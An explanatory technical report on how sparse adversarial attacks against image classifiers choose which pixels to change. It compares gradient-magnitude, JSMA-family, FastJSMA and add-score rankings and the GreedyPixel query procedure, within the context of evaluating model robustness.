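# Saliency-ranked pixel selection in sparse adversarial attacks

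## What a sparse attack is and why choosing pixels is hard

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would still recognise it. The best-known examples are images. A sparse adversarial attack changes only a few pixels, each possibly by a large amount, so the attacker has to choose which ones to change. Many attacks rank the pixels by an estimate of how much each one matters to the classifier, then change the highest-ranked pixels first.

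Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points to work on fooling spam filters in 2004 and to two groups that independently used gradients to find adversarial examples in 2013. Most research since then has limited the size of the change to the image, as *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) notes, while sparse attacks limit the number of changed coordinates. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, give broken pixels in an LED screen and stickers on a road sign as physical counterparts of sparse attacks.

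To a classifier, a colour image is a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, usually scaled between 0 and 1. Two image collections recur throughout the literature. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and each image is 32 by 32, or 1,024 pixels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and researchers usually resize its images to 224 by 224, or 50,176 pixels.

The classifier returns a score f_j for each class j. If y is the true class, the margin at an image x′ is

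m(x′) = f_y(x′) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x′),

that is, the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 7.1 for "cat", 4.0 for "dog" and less for everything else. The margin is 3.1. Once "dog" overtakes "cat" the margin drops below zero, and the attack has succeeded. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, and Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, both built attacks that push this number down.

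The gradient of the margin is a list of slopes, one for each colour value in the image (3,072 on CIFAR-10). Each slope is the rate at which the margin would change if that value increased by a tiny amount. This is an important limitation because a sparse attack makes large changes.

The pixel budget, k, is the largest number of pixels an attack may change. The support is the set of pixels it currently changes. Budgets are small. For example, 20 pixels is about 2% of a CIFAR-10 image, and 50 pixels is about 0.1% of an ImageNet image.

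### Counting changed pixels and limiting the size of each change

Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A bound of 4/255 lets the attacker change every colour value in the image, but only by up to 4, which is barely visible. A pixel budget instead limits the attacker to a small fraction of the pixels but lets each one change by any amount, even from black to white.

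The altered versions of an image that obey the 4/255 bound form a convex set, which means that averaging any two of them gives another that obeys it. A pixel budget lacks this property, because averaging two versions with 20 changed pixels each can give one with 40. Zhong and Liu attribute the difficulty of sparse attacks to this lack of convexity. Projected gradient descent, the standard method for size bounds, takes a step along the gradient and then moves back to the nearest permitted image. Moving back trims each value slightly under a 4/255 bound, but it discards most of the step under a pixel budget.

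GreedyPixel reports results in both settings, and they differ widely. Under the 4/255 bound, the attack fooled ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, on 60.0% of images and used an average of 13,152 evaluations per image. Without the size bound, it fooled the model on 99.9% of images with an average of 980 evaluations. The unbounded run had no fixed pixel budget either; the attack stopped as soon as the model misclassified the image. The attack uses eight evaluations per pixel, so the bounded run visited more than 1,600 pixels in an average image. Some of the evidence on pixel rankings comes from this bounded setting, where each pixel contributes little and the attack must go through many of them. That makes it weaker evidence about an attack that may change only 20 pixels.

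Papers that count changes may count different things. Zhong and Liu treat a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values changes. Other work counts each changed colour value separately, and Croce and colleagues warn that results under the two conventions are not directly comparable. A ResNet-50 misclassified 95.8% of ImageNet test images when their own attack could change up to 50 pixels, and 88.8% when it could change up to 50 individual colour values.

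A pixel budget can also apply to each image or only to the average across images. Some attacks train a neural network, called a generator, to produce perturbations, and their developers have reported the share of changed pixels averaged over a whole dataset. An average lets the generator change more pixels in difficult images if it changes fewer in easier ones. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) rescored such attacks, counting a success only if the image itself stayed within the budget. Its budgets are around 10% of the pixels, about a hundred times larger than a budget of 50 pixels on ImageNet.

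### What the attacker can see, and what it costs

NIST sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data, and can run it forwards to get the scores and backwards to get the gradient. Few real attackers have this access, but NIST explains that researchers assume it to test a system against the worst case.

The white-box setting doesn't limit how many times an attack can evaluate the model, so papers compare attacks by the computation they use. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which combines a gradient ranking with random search, counts a forward pass through the model as one unit and a backward pass as two. A step that uses the gradient needs both passes and takes three units, while a step that only reads the model's scores takes one. Two attacks that both run for 10,000 iterations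 can therefore differ threefold in computation.

A black-box attacker can only submit images to the model and read its outputs. With score-based access, the output includes a score for every class, so the attacker can compute the margin of any candidate image but not a gradient. Each submission counts as one query, and the attacker has to limit the number of queries. Croce and colleagues allow 10,000 queries per image, and Wang and colleagues allow 20,000.

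Many black-box attackers can also obtain a surrogate model, which they can inspect and which does roughly the same job as the target. They compute gradients on the surrogate, which uses no queries, and save their queries for checking candidate images on the target. GreedyPixel works this way and takes its pixel ranking entirely from the surrogate.

The checking matters because a surrogate only approximates the target. Wang and colleagues also tested DeCoWA, an attack that builds the whole adversarial image on the surrogate and never queries the target. On CIFAR-10 under the 4/255 bound, it fooled the target on 8.7% of images. When the surrogate was the target itself, the figure rose to 70.5%. GreedyPixel succeeded on every image, using a surrogate that differed from the target and about 2,000 queries per image.

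In a harsher version of black-box access, the attacker sees only the winning label. Without a margin to watch, the attacker cannot tell whether a failed candidate came close to changing that label. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and restores pixels to their original values, keeping a restoration only if the label stays wrong. Each test takes one query. An ordering is still useful here for choosing which pixels to restore.

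### How many choices there are

Every sparse attack involves choosing which pixels to change and what values to give them. Croce and colleagues write these choices as a set of positions and a separate list of values, while Zhong and Liu multiply a table of magnitudes by a mask of zeros and ones. This report covers the choice of pixels and discusses values only where they affect that choice.

Values are the more manageable decision. Attacks commonly push each colour value to one end of its permitted range, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 candidate colours for a pixel, few enough to try them all. Positions are another matter. The number of ways to choose 20 pixels out of 1,024 is

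1024! / (20! × 1004!) ≈ 5.5 × 10⁴¹.

A computer that tested a billion sets per second would need more than 10²⁵ years to test every set of 20 pixels. Allowing eight colours for each pixel multiplies the count by another 10¹⁸ or so, and for 50 pixels out of 50,176 the number of position sets alone is around 10¹⁷⁰. No shortcut is likely to remove the problem in general, because finding the smallest set of changes that fools a classifier is NP-hard, as Zhou and colleagues note. No known method solves every problem of that class in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

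The number of possible pixel sets can overstate the difficulty, because an attacker needs only one that works, and an enormous number may work on an undefended model when the pixel budget is large. Croce and colleagues attacked VGG, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 150 pixels and a random search that used no gradients. The attack succeeded on every image, with a median of 25 queries. Choosing pixels well becomes important when the budget is small or when developers have trained the model to resist attack.

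Testing pixels one at a time avoids searching through combinations, but it can take too many queries on large images. Trying eight colours at each position takes 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 queries on CIFAR-10, which Wang and colleagues regard as feasible. On ImageNet it takes about 401,000. CornerSearch, an earlier attack, begins with this kind of sweep, which alone would have taken more than 40 times the 10,000 queries that Croce and colleagues allowed.

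A gradient replaces the sweep with one backward pass through the model, which gives the slope for every colour value of every pixel at once. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, reports that a full gradient takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function once, and typically two to three times as much. A textbook, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), gives a multiple of about four to five. Neither multiple depends on the number of pixels, so for ImageNet a gradient takes as much computation as a handful of evaluations, while the sweep takes 401,000 evaluations.

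An attacker can turn the slopes into one saliency score per pixel and sort the pixels by score. This replaces a search among 10⁴¹ sets with a ranked list of 1,024 pixels. The result is less certain, because the gradient only estimates the effect of changing each pixel on its own, which the sweep measures. Neither method shows how 20 pixels will act together.

### Reading the results, and why weak attacks are a problem

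Papers report the outcome of an attack as attack success rate or robust accuracy. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. A stronger attack produces a higher success rate and a lower robust accuracy.

Success rate and robust accuracy also have different denominators. Suppose a model correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 test images before the attack. Success rate is usually calculated over those 950 images, leaving out the 50 that the model already gets wrong. If the attack changes 855 of the 950 to a wrong classification, its success rate is 90%. The model still classifies 95 of the 1,000 images correctly, so its robust accuracy is 9.5%. Some papers instead report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, or 90.5% in this example. All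 of these figures are hard to interpret without the pixel budget and the number of queries or steps the attack used.

Most sparse attacks exist to test how good a model is, so robust accuracy is usually a more suitable measure than success rate, which is natural for judging the attack itself. Attackers outside the laboratory often don't use such methods. For example, NIST describes a commercial phishing detector whose adversaries had cropped, masked and blurred their images, with no sign of optimisation.

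An adversarial example shows that the model is vulnerable on that image, but an attack that finds none may have missed one that exists within the budget. A poor attack therefore makes a model look safer than it is. Robust accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on the true figure, and *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard for defended models, treats it as one.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks for size-bounded changes, and tested it on more than 50 published classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had claimed in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. AutoAttack is still RobustBench's standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Zhong and Liu later built sparse-AutoAttack,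 a counterpart for attacks that limit the number of changed pixels. It combines their own gradient-based attack, sPGD, with the random search of Croce and colleagues.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to test an attack without needing a stronger one. The evaluator modifies the defended model so that it is vulnerable by construction, then runs the same attack on it. If the attack fails on the modified model, its failure on the unmodified model is not evidence of robustness.

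*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports results for a CIFAR-10 model trained to withstand the sparse attack sPGD. With a budget of 20 pixels, the stronger of two sPGD variants left the model with a robust accuracy of 75.0%. Random search, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 35.2%. RobustBench treats a black-box attack that beats the white-box ones as a warning sign that an evaluation overstates robustness, and here the sPGD evaluation overstated it by about 40 points.

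## How pixels are scored from gradients

To rank pixels by their gradients, an attack must first combine the gradients of each pixel's three color channels into a single saliency score. The simplest formula uses only the magnitudes of the gradients. Later formulas also account for whether a change helps the attack, which classes the model is close to predicting, and how much a pixel's value can change before it reaches the limit of its range.

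### Gradient magnitude

Write g_c for the slope of the margin with respect to colour channel c of a pixel. The gradient magnitude of the pixel is

|g_red| + |g_green| + |g_blue|.

A pixel with red, green and blue slopes of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1 scores 1.0, the sum of their absolute values. The formula uses absolute values because an attack can move each channel in either direction. Here it would lower the margin by reducing red, whose slope is positive, and raising green, whose slope is negative. If the signs were kept, red and green would nearly cancel and the pixel would score 0.2.

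Researchers first used saliency maps to visualise which parts of an image influence a classifier. Gradient magnitude suits that purpose because it measures how sensitive the model is to a tiny change at each pixel. A sparse attack must also account for each pixel's current value, which limits how much the attack can change it.

An example with three grey pixels shows why this matters. Pixel A has a value of 0.9 and a slope of −3, B has 0.2 and −1, and C has 0.5 and +1.2. Ranking by slope magnitude gives the order A, C, B. But A lowers the margin only if it gets brighter, and it can rise by only 0.1 before it is white, so the predicted fall in the margin is 0.3. B has a third of A's slope but can rise by 0.8, so its predicted fall is 0.8.

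### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) was an early sparse attack, and its score depends on the direction of a change as well as its size. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed it to push an image into one particular wrong class, the target class t. For each pixel i, the attack needs two numbers:

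- a_i, the slope of the target class's score;
- b_i, the sum of the slopes of all the other classes' scores.

When the attack brightens pixels, the saliency score is

S_i = a_i × |b_i| if a_i > 0 and b_i < 0, and S_i = 0 otherwise.

The two sign conditions require that brightening the pixel raises the target's score and lowers the combined score of the other classes. Multiplying the two numbers favours pixels that do both substantially. For example, a pixel with a = 4 and b = −0.1 scores 0.4, while a pixel with a = 2 and b = −2 scores 4. An attack that darkens pixels uses the same product with both sign conditions reversed.

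The Jacobian in JSMA's name is the table of slopes of every class score with respect to every input value. Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in ten classes. Each greyscale image has 784 pixels (28 by 28), so the table has 7,840 slopes.

Very few individual pixels meet both sign conditions, so JSMA scores pairs. It adds the a values of the two pixels, adds their b values, and applies the same conditions and product to the sums. A pixel that narrowly fails one condition can then be selected if the other pixel compensates. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each fails one condition and would score zero alone. Their sums, a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, meet both conditions and give a score of 26.55.

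Scoring pixels in pairs makes the search much larger. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, a CIFAR-10 image has 523,776, and an ImageNet image has about 1.26 billion. Groups of three or more would let pixels compensate for each other even more, but Papernot and colleagues rejected them because the number of combinations grows with the size of the group.

After finding the best pair, JSMA sets both pixels to full brightness, then recomputes the Jacobian at the modified image to find the next pair instead of following a fixed list. Pixels that reach 0 or 1 leave the search domain, so the next search is smaller, but the attack cannot undo a bad choice. The search domain initially includes every pixel in the image, even those that are already white. Since the score contains only slopes, JSMA can choose a pair in which one pixel is already white and cannot be made brighter.

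#### Raw scores or probabilities

A classifier usually converts its raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Papernot and colleagues computed gradients of the raw scores instead, because softmax produced extreme gradients and made the saliency map less accurate.

Using probabilities also simplifies the formula. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the other classes together lose whatever the target class gains. This makes b_i equal to −a_i for every pixel. The two sign conditions then become the same, and the score becomes a_i squared. The best pair is the two pixels with the highest a_i, so the attack doesn't need to search through pairs.

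Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, compared gradients of the model's output probabilities with gradients of its raw scores and found that probabilities worked better on models without an effective defence. On MNIST, JSMA changed an average of 17.9 pixels with probabilities and 52.0 with raw scores. On CIFAR-10, it changed an average of 15.5 colour values with probabilities and 42.2 with raw scores. The attack succeeded on every image in all of these runs, and the averages count only the easiest target class for each image.

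The result reversed on models trained with defensive distillation, which retrains a model on softened probabilities and pushes its gradients towards zero. On these models, JSMA succeeded on 0.1% of MNIST images when it used probabilities and on all of them when it used raw scores. A probability close to 0 or 1 barely changes when the image changes slightly, even when the raw scores do change. Raw scores are therefore safer for an evaluation, although they can lead the attack to change more pixels than necessary.

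#### The original MNIST result

Papernot and colleagues attacked LeNet, an early digit classifier, with 30,000 images. They tried to make LeNet classify each image as each of the nine wrong digits, which gave 270,000 attempts. Each attempt could change up to 14.5% of the pixels. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of attempts, and the successful ones changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

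"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" also ran JSMA from a completely black image to check what the scores pick out. For the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, the pixels it brightened formed a recognisable digit. This is evidence that the scores find pixels relevant to a class, but not that they find the smallest set.

Darkening pixels worked less well, with a success rate of 64.7% over 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels leaves less information for the network to use. Another likely reason is that most of an MNIST image is black background, which cannot get any darker.

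The 97% figure also depended on the network. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) ran JSMA on two other versions of LeNet. The attack succeeded in 96.7% of attempts on a network with 98.94% test accuracy, but in only 87.34% on one with 99.49%. Both networks were small and undefended, so these results are weak evidence of how JSMA would perform on a modern robust model.

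### Choosing the class and direction at each step

Standard JSMA requires the attacker to choose a target class, and some targets are much harder than others. On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues found that 1 and 7 were hard targets, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. An attacker who only wants a misclassification doesn't need to choose a hard target.

Wiyatno and Xu removed this restriction in two stages. Their non-targeted JSMA replaces the target class with the true class and reverses the sign conditions, so it selects pixels that lower the true class's score and raise the scores of other classes. It stops as soon as the model predicts any wrong class.

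Maximal JSMA also doesn't fix in advance whether pixels are brightened or darkened. At each step, it scores both changes for every pair of pixels and every class, then makes the change with the highest score. Attackers can also use smaller steps that leave a pixel partway through its range, so a pixel might be brightened in one step and darkened in the next. To prevent this, the attack records each pixel's last direction and removes the pixel from the search if it reverses.

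An attack that can choose whether to brighten or darken pixels can need far fewer changes than one restricted to the less effective direction. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale clothing images, JSMA changed 17.5 pixels on average when it could only brighten them and 32.3 when it could only darken them. Maximal JSMA changed 18.8 without a preset direction.

Maximal JSMA didn't consistently change fewer values than the best targeted attack. On MNIST, it changed 14.1 pixels, compared with 17.9 for brightening JSMA, but on CIFAR-10 it changed 19.1 colour values, compared with 15.5 for brightening JSMA. The comparison favours the targeted attack because Wiyatno and Xu tried every target class and kept the one that needed the fewest steps, while Maximal JSMA gets a similar result from a single run.

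However, a wider search takes longer. Combey and colleagues attacked 1,000 traffic-sign images from a dataset with 43 classes. Non-targeted JSMA succeeded on 91.35% of them in 3,604 seconds, and Maximal JSMA succeeded on 98.44% in 7,470 seconds.

### Weighting the classes and measuring the room

JSMA gives every non-target class equal weight when it computes b_i. Combey and colleagues argue that this is a mistake because most of these classes have no chance of being predicted. Suppose a ten-class model gives class 1 a probability of 0.50, class 2 a probability of 0.49, class 3 a probability of 0.01 and the rest zero. An attack that aims for class 2 mainly needs to lower the probability of class 1, but seven of the nine slopes in b_i belong to classes whose probability is already zero.

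These irrelevant classes can make JSMA reject a good pixel. For example, brightening a pixel might raise class 2, lower class 1 with a slope of −2, leave class 3 unchanged, and raise each of the seven remaining classes with a slope of 0.5. Then b = −2 + 7 × 0.5 = +1.5, which violates the second sign condition, so the pixel scores zero.

Weighted JSMA multiplies each slope in b_i by the probability of its class. In the example, the sum becomes 0.50 × (−2) = −1, and the pixel passes. Combey and colleagues justify the weights with the slope of the logarithm of the target's probability. If p_j is the probability of class j and f_j is its raw score, the slope with respect to pixel i is

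∂ log p_t / ∂x_i = (1 − p_t) ∂f_t/∂x_i − Σ_{j≠t} p_j ∂f_j/∂x_i.

The weighted sum on the right replaces b_i. Raising the target's probability therefore requires a high slope for the target and low slopes for its likely rivals, while classes with almost no probability contribute almost nothing to the sum. This weighting may also explain why Wiyatno and Xu found that JSMA changed fewer pixels when it used probabilities. The slope of a probability already includes these weights, unlike the slope of a raw score.

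Taylor JSMA keeps the weights and also accounts for how far each pixel can still change. For an attack that brightens pixels, it multiplies both the target's slope and the weighted sum by 1 − x_i, where x_i is the pixel's current value. The name comes from the first-order Taylor estimate of a change, which is a slope multiplied by a distance. The score is the product of the two terms, so a single pixel's score scales with (1 − x_i)². If the slopes are equal, a pixel at 0.2 scores 64 times as high as a pixel at 0.9 because it has eight times as much room to brighten.

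Combey and colleagues compared the three formulas on undefended models. They attacked every correctly classified test image, targeting each wrong class in turn. The averages below are for CIFAR-10, count individual colour values, and include only successful attempts.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST pixels changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.63 | 84.91% | 46.13 |
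| Weighted JSMA | 96.98% | 38.10 | 94.99% | 38.82 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.68% | 35.50 | 96.96% | 37.45 |

Most of the improvement came from the class weights, which added about ten percentage points on both datasets. Accounting for the room each pixel has left to change added about two more. Neither change makes a step noticeably slower, and Weighted JSMA and Taylor JSMA both finish sooner than JSMA because they need fewer steps. For 1,000 MNIST images, JSMA took 3,964 seconds, Weighted JSMA took 3,092 and Taylor JSMA took 2,797.

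Combey and colleagues also ran a sparse attack by Carlini and Wagner, which starts by changing the whole image and then repeatedly removes the changes that matter least. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, it succeeded in 99.89% of attempts and changed 24.97 values on average, about a third fewer than Taylor JSMA. But it took around an hour and a half to produce nine adversarial examples, compared with 100 seconds for the saliency attacks.

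### Avoiding the pair search

All of these variants compare pairs of pixels, which makes them impractical on large images. If an image has M pixels and the model has N classes, one search takes time proportional to M² × N. Doubling the width and height of the image quadruples M, so the search takes sixteen times as long.

Gao, Xu and colleagues, in *FastJSMA*, presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, replaced the Jacobian with two gradients. Each gradient needs one backward pass, however many classes there are. To obtain them, FastJSMA invents two sets of desired outputs for the model and computes the gradient of the loss between the actual and desired outputs:

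- The suppression gradient comes from desired outputs in which the true class is lower by 1. The attack can also raise one candidate class by √N.
- The excitation gradient comes from desired outputs in which the true class is lower by 1 and every other class is higher by 1.

It is easier to see what these gradients contain by choosing a specific loss. With half the squared error, and with the desired outputs held constant, they work out to

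suppression: ∇f_y − √N ∇f_c,

excitation: ∇f_y − Σ_{j≠y} ∇f_j,

where f_j is now the model's output for class j, y is the true class and c is the candidate. The excitation gradient combines the same two ingredients as non-targeted JSMA, the slope of the true class and the summed slopes of the others. But it subtracts one from the other, while JSMA multiplies them.

FastJSMA then divides each gradient by its mean absolute value, multiplies the suppression gradient by N, and adds the two gradients. The sum is each pixel's gain, and FastJSMA removes pixels whose gain is below a threshold.

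When the score is additive, the combined gain of two pixels is the sum of their separate gains, so the best pair is always the two highest-ranked pixels and the attack doesn't need to search over pairs. JSMA instead uses the product (a_p + a_q) × |b_p + b_q|, in which the value of pixel p depends on its partner q, so the attack has to compare pairs.

Gao and colleagues call FastJSMA's formulation mathematically equivalent to JSMA's, but it is better understood as a new score based on similar information, because a sum and a product can rank pixels differently. For example, a pixel with components of 5 and 0.1 has a slightly larger sum than one with components of 2.5 and 2.5 (5.1 versus 5.0), but a much smaller product (0.5 versus 6.25).

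To choose which candidate class to raise, the attack tries the wrong classes with the highest predicted scores one by one and stops at the first that leads to a misclassification. Trying about √N candidates takes total time proportional to M × √N. If they all fail, the attack uses the version without a candidate.

Gao and colleagues tested FastJSMA on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with a budget of 8 pixels on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Times are average microseconds per image.

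| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 time | CIFAR-100 success | CIFAR-100 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 7.55% | 3 | 15.31% | 3 |
| Non-targeted JSMA | 43.79% | 11,769 | 43.87% | 61,166 |
| Weighted JSMA | 51.56% | 8,641 | 49.78% | 51,065 |
| FastJSMA | 43.98% | 339 | 45.30% | 751 |

FastJSMA was about 35 times faster than non-targeted JSMA on CIFAR-10 and 81 times faster on CIFAR-100, with a similar success rate. On ImageNet, the two older attacks ran out of memory, while FastJSMA succeeded on 54.89% of images with a budget of 196 pixels and took about 8 milliseconds per image.

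Part of the speed may come from computing the ranking less often. The time per image stayed between 318 and 411 microseconds as Gao and colleagues varied the number of changed pixels from 2 to 50. It would have risen much more if the attack had recomputed its gradients after every pixel, as JSMA does after every pair. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of avoiding the pair search.

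Both gradients helped on CIFAR-10, where success fell to 35.75% with the suppression gradient alone and to 30.66% with the excitation gradient alone. Their balance depends on the number of classes, N. Multiplying by N makes the suppression gradient on average 10 times as large as the excitation gradient on CIFAR-10, but 1,000 times as large on ImageNet. The excitation gradient can therefore hardly affect the ranking on ImageNet, and Gao and colleagues report no ablation there to show whether it still contributes.

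FastJSMA is also a weak choice when the attacker has more computation available. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 reached 69.5% with 50 pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that a random search with only 10 pixels and 10,000 queries reduced a similar undefended model's robust accuracy to 0.1%. FastJSMA reduces computation enough to make a saliency attack practical on large images, but its failures are poor evidence that a model is robust.

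### The add score

The add score returns to the margin and predicts how far it would fall if the attack set one more pixel to its best allowed value. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* defines it for pixels outside the current support. Suppose channel c of the pixel has value x_c and slope g_c, and the attack changes the value by v_c. The new value must stay between 0 and 1, so v_c must lie between −x_c and 1 − x_c. The gradient predicts a fall of −g_c v_c in that channel, and the add score Φ is the largest total fall:

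Φ = max_v Σ_c (−g_c v_c) = Σ_c max_{v_c} (−g_c v_c)

 = Σ_c max(−g_c(1 − x_c), g_c x_c).

The first line holds because the attack can choose each channel's value separately. The second holds because −g_c v_c is linear in v_c, so it is highest at one end of the interval. The two ends correspond to setting the channel to 1 and to 0.

The formula therefore also gives the pixel's new colour. If the slope is negative, the attack sets the channel to 1, and if it is positive, the attack sets the channel to 0. The colour pixel from the start of this section has slopes of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1. If its red, green and blue values are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, red can fall by 0.2, which contributes 0.10 to the add score. Green can rise by 0.4, which contributes 0.16, and blue can fall by 0.9, which contributes 0.09. The add score is 0.35, and the pixel becomes pure green.

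A pixel's add score is the sum, over its channels, of the gradient's size multiplied by how far the channel's value can move within the allowed range in the direction that helps the attack. The gradient magnitude score leaves out this distance, so the two scores produce the same ranking only when differences in distance don't affect the order, as in an image where every value is 0.5. The add score takes one more multiplication per channel and no extra passes through the model.

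For the three grey pixels, the scores are as follows:

| Pixel | Value | Slope | Magnitude | Best new value | Room | Add score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −3 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | −1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | +1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The add score ranks the pixels B, C, A, while magnitude ranks them A, C, B. Suppose the margin starts at 1.0, the model is linear and the attack may change two pixels. Magnitude selects A and C, and changing them lowers the margin by 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, to 0.1. The attack fails even though it gives both pixels their best values. The add score selects B and C, and changing them lowers the margin by 1.4, to −0.4, so the attack succeeds.

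The add score also differs from JSMA in how it treats rival classes. The gradient of the margin depends only on the true class and its strongest rival, so classes with no chance of being predicted cannot distort the ranking, and the attacker doesn't have to choose a target. However, the score doesn't count how much a pixel raises the model's output for the class currently in third place, even if that class would be easier to reach.

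### Why the add score is optimal for a linear margin

If the margin is exactly linear, no set of k pixels can lower it further than the k pixels with the highest add scores.

First, fix any set S of at most k pixels. In a linear model, the total change in the margin is the sum of the changes from each pixel, and changing one pixel has no effect on the slopes of the others. The attack can therefore choose the best value for each pixel separately. Since the largest fall from pixel i is Φ_i, the lowest margin the attack can reach with S is

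m(x) − Σ_{i∈S} Φ_i.

The problem is now to find the set with the largest sum of add scores. Suppose S has k pixels but includes a pixel j outside the top k and omits a pixel i in the top k. Replacing j with i changes the sum by Φ_i − Φ_j, which is at least zero because i ranks at least as high as j. Repeating this exchange turns S into the top k without reducing the sum. If S has fewer than k pixels, adding another cannot reduce the sum either, since a pixel can always be left unchanged, which means its add score is never negative. The top k pixels therefore give the lowest possible margin.

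So if changing the top k pixels doesn't fool a linear model, changing any other k pixels won't either. To find the smallest successful set, the attacker adds up the scores from the top of the list until the total exceeds the starting margin. In the example, B alone gives 0.8, which is less than the margin of 1.0, so one pixel is not enough. B and C together give 1.4, so the minimum is two.

The proof needs a small extension for linear classifiers with N > 2 classes, because the rival class that determines the margin can change as the image changes. The attacker can rank the pixels separately for each rival, using the difference between the true class's score and that rival's score. Each difference is linear, so the proof applies to it, and the best result across the N − 1 rankings is optimal. For CIFAR-10, this takes 9 sorted lists.

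Both steps of the proof depend on the slopes staying constant. In a neural network, a pixel's slope can change as the attack alters that pixel or any other.

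## Working down a list computed once

A neural network's gradients change during an attack, so a ranking computed once needs some check. GreedyPixel, which Wang and colleagues published in an IEEE security journal in 2025, ranks the pixels once and then tests each one on the target model before keeping a change. It also runs with any ordering, including a random one, so researchers can use it to measure how much a fixed ranking helps.

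### How GreedyPixel works

The attack first scores each pixel by the gradient magnitude of the surrogate model's margin at the unmodified image. It then sorts the pixels by score into a fixed list, which Wang and colleagues call a priority map.

The difference between gradient magnitude and the add score hardly matters under a size bound. If every channel can move by up to ε in either direction, the add score becomes

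Φ = Σ_c max_{|v_c| ≤ ε} (−g_c v_c) = ε Σ_c |g_c|,

which is the gradient magnitude multiplied by a constant. The two scores then rank the pixels identically, except for pixels so close to black or white that a channel cannot move the full distance. Without the size bound, the two rankings can differ, as they did for the three grey pixels.

The attack then turns to the target and takes the pixels in order. At each pixel it does the following:

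1. It builds eight candidate images, one for each way of adding ε to or subtracting ε from the pixel's three original colour values. With a bound of 4/255, a channel at 0.500 becomes either 0.484 or 0.516.
2. It submits all eight images to the target and computes the margin of each.
3. It keeps the colour with the lowest margin if that margin is below the current one. Otherwise it leaves the pixel as it was.
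4. It stops if the margin is below zero or the queries have run out, and otherwise moves to the next pixel.

Suppose the cat photograph from the first section starts with a margin of 3.10. At the first pixel, the eight margins range from 3.04 to 3.17, so the attack keeps the colour that gave 3.04. At the second pixel, the lowest of the eight margins is 3.05, so the attack discards all eight candidates and the margin stays at 3.04. The attack has now used 16 queries and changed one pixel.

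The comparison in step 3 stops the margin from rising. An earlier version of the algorithm left it out and always took the best of the eight colours, even when all eight made the image harder to misclassify. The comparison takes no extra queries because the attack already knows the current margin.

When the attack reaches the end of the list, it starts again from the top in the same order. A new colour replaces the pixel's earlier change, so the pixel stays within ε of its original value. A second visit can help because other pixels have changed since the first. GreedyPixel has an optional refresh period, but the results in this section come from runs without it.

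The surrogate determines only the order in which the attack tries pixels. The attack uses the target's scores to choose each pixel's colour and decide whether to keep it. A poor surrogate can therefore waste queries on unhelpful pixels, but it cannot increase the margin.

#### Why only eight colours, and why all eight

Under the 4/255 bound, a channel could take nine whole-number changes, from −4 to +4. GreedyPixel uses only the two extremes. To justify this, Wang and colleagues examined 1,000 successful adversarial examples from AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, 70.4% of the colour values had changed by the full 4/255. On ImageNet, only 42.2% had, and 13.2% had not changed at all. The restriction matches AutoAttack's solutions better on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, although where AutoAttack made a smaller change, the full change might have worked at least as well.

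GreedyPixel avoids searching through combinations of pixels by settling one pixel at a time with the others held fixed.

An attack could use one query per pixel instead of eight by picking the colour from the sign of each slope and testing only that one. But *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that this colour was the best of the eight in only 15% to 36% of cases on most models, compared with 12.5% for a random guess. Those measurements used the target's own gradients and let each channel move to 0 or 1. The signs should be more reliable for changes of 4/255, because a slope predicts the effect of a small change better than that of a large one. Signs from a surrogate add another source of error, since the direction that helps may differ between the surrogate and the target.

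Testing all eight colours finds the best of them for the current image, but the attack then tests only an eighth as many pixels with the same number of queries. Wang and colleagues run the eight candidates in parallel, which makes the attack faster without reducing the query count.

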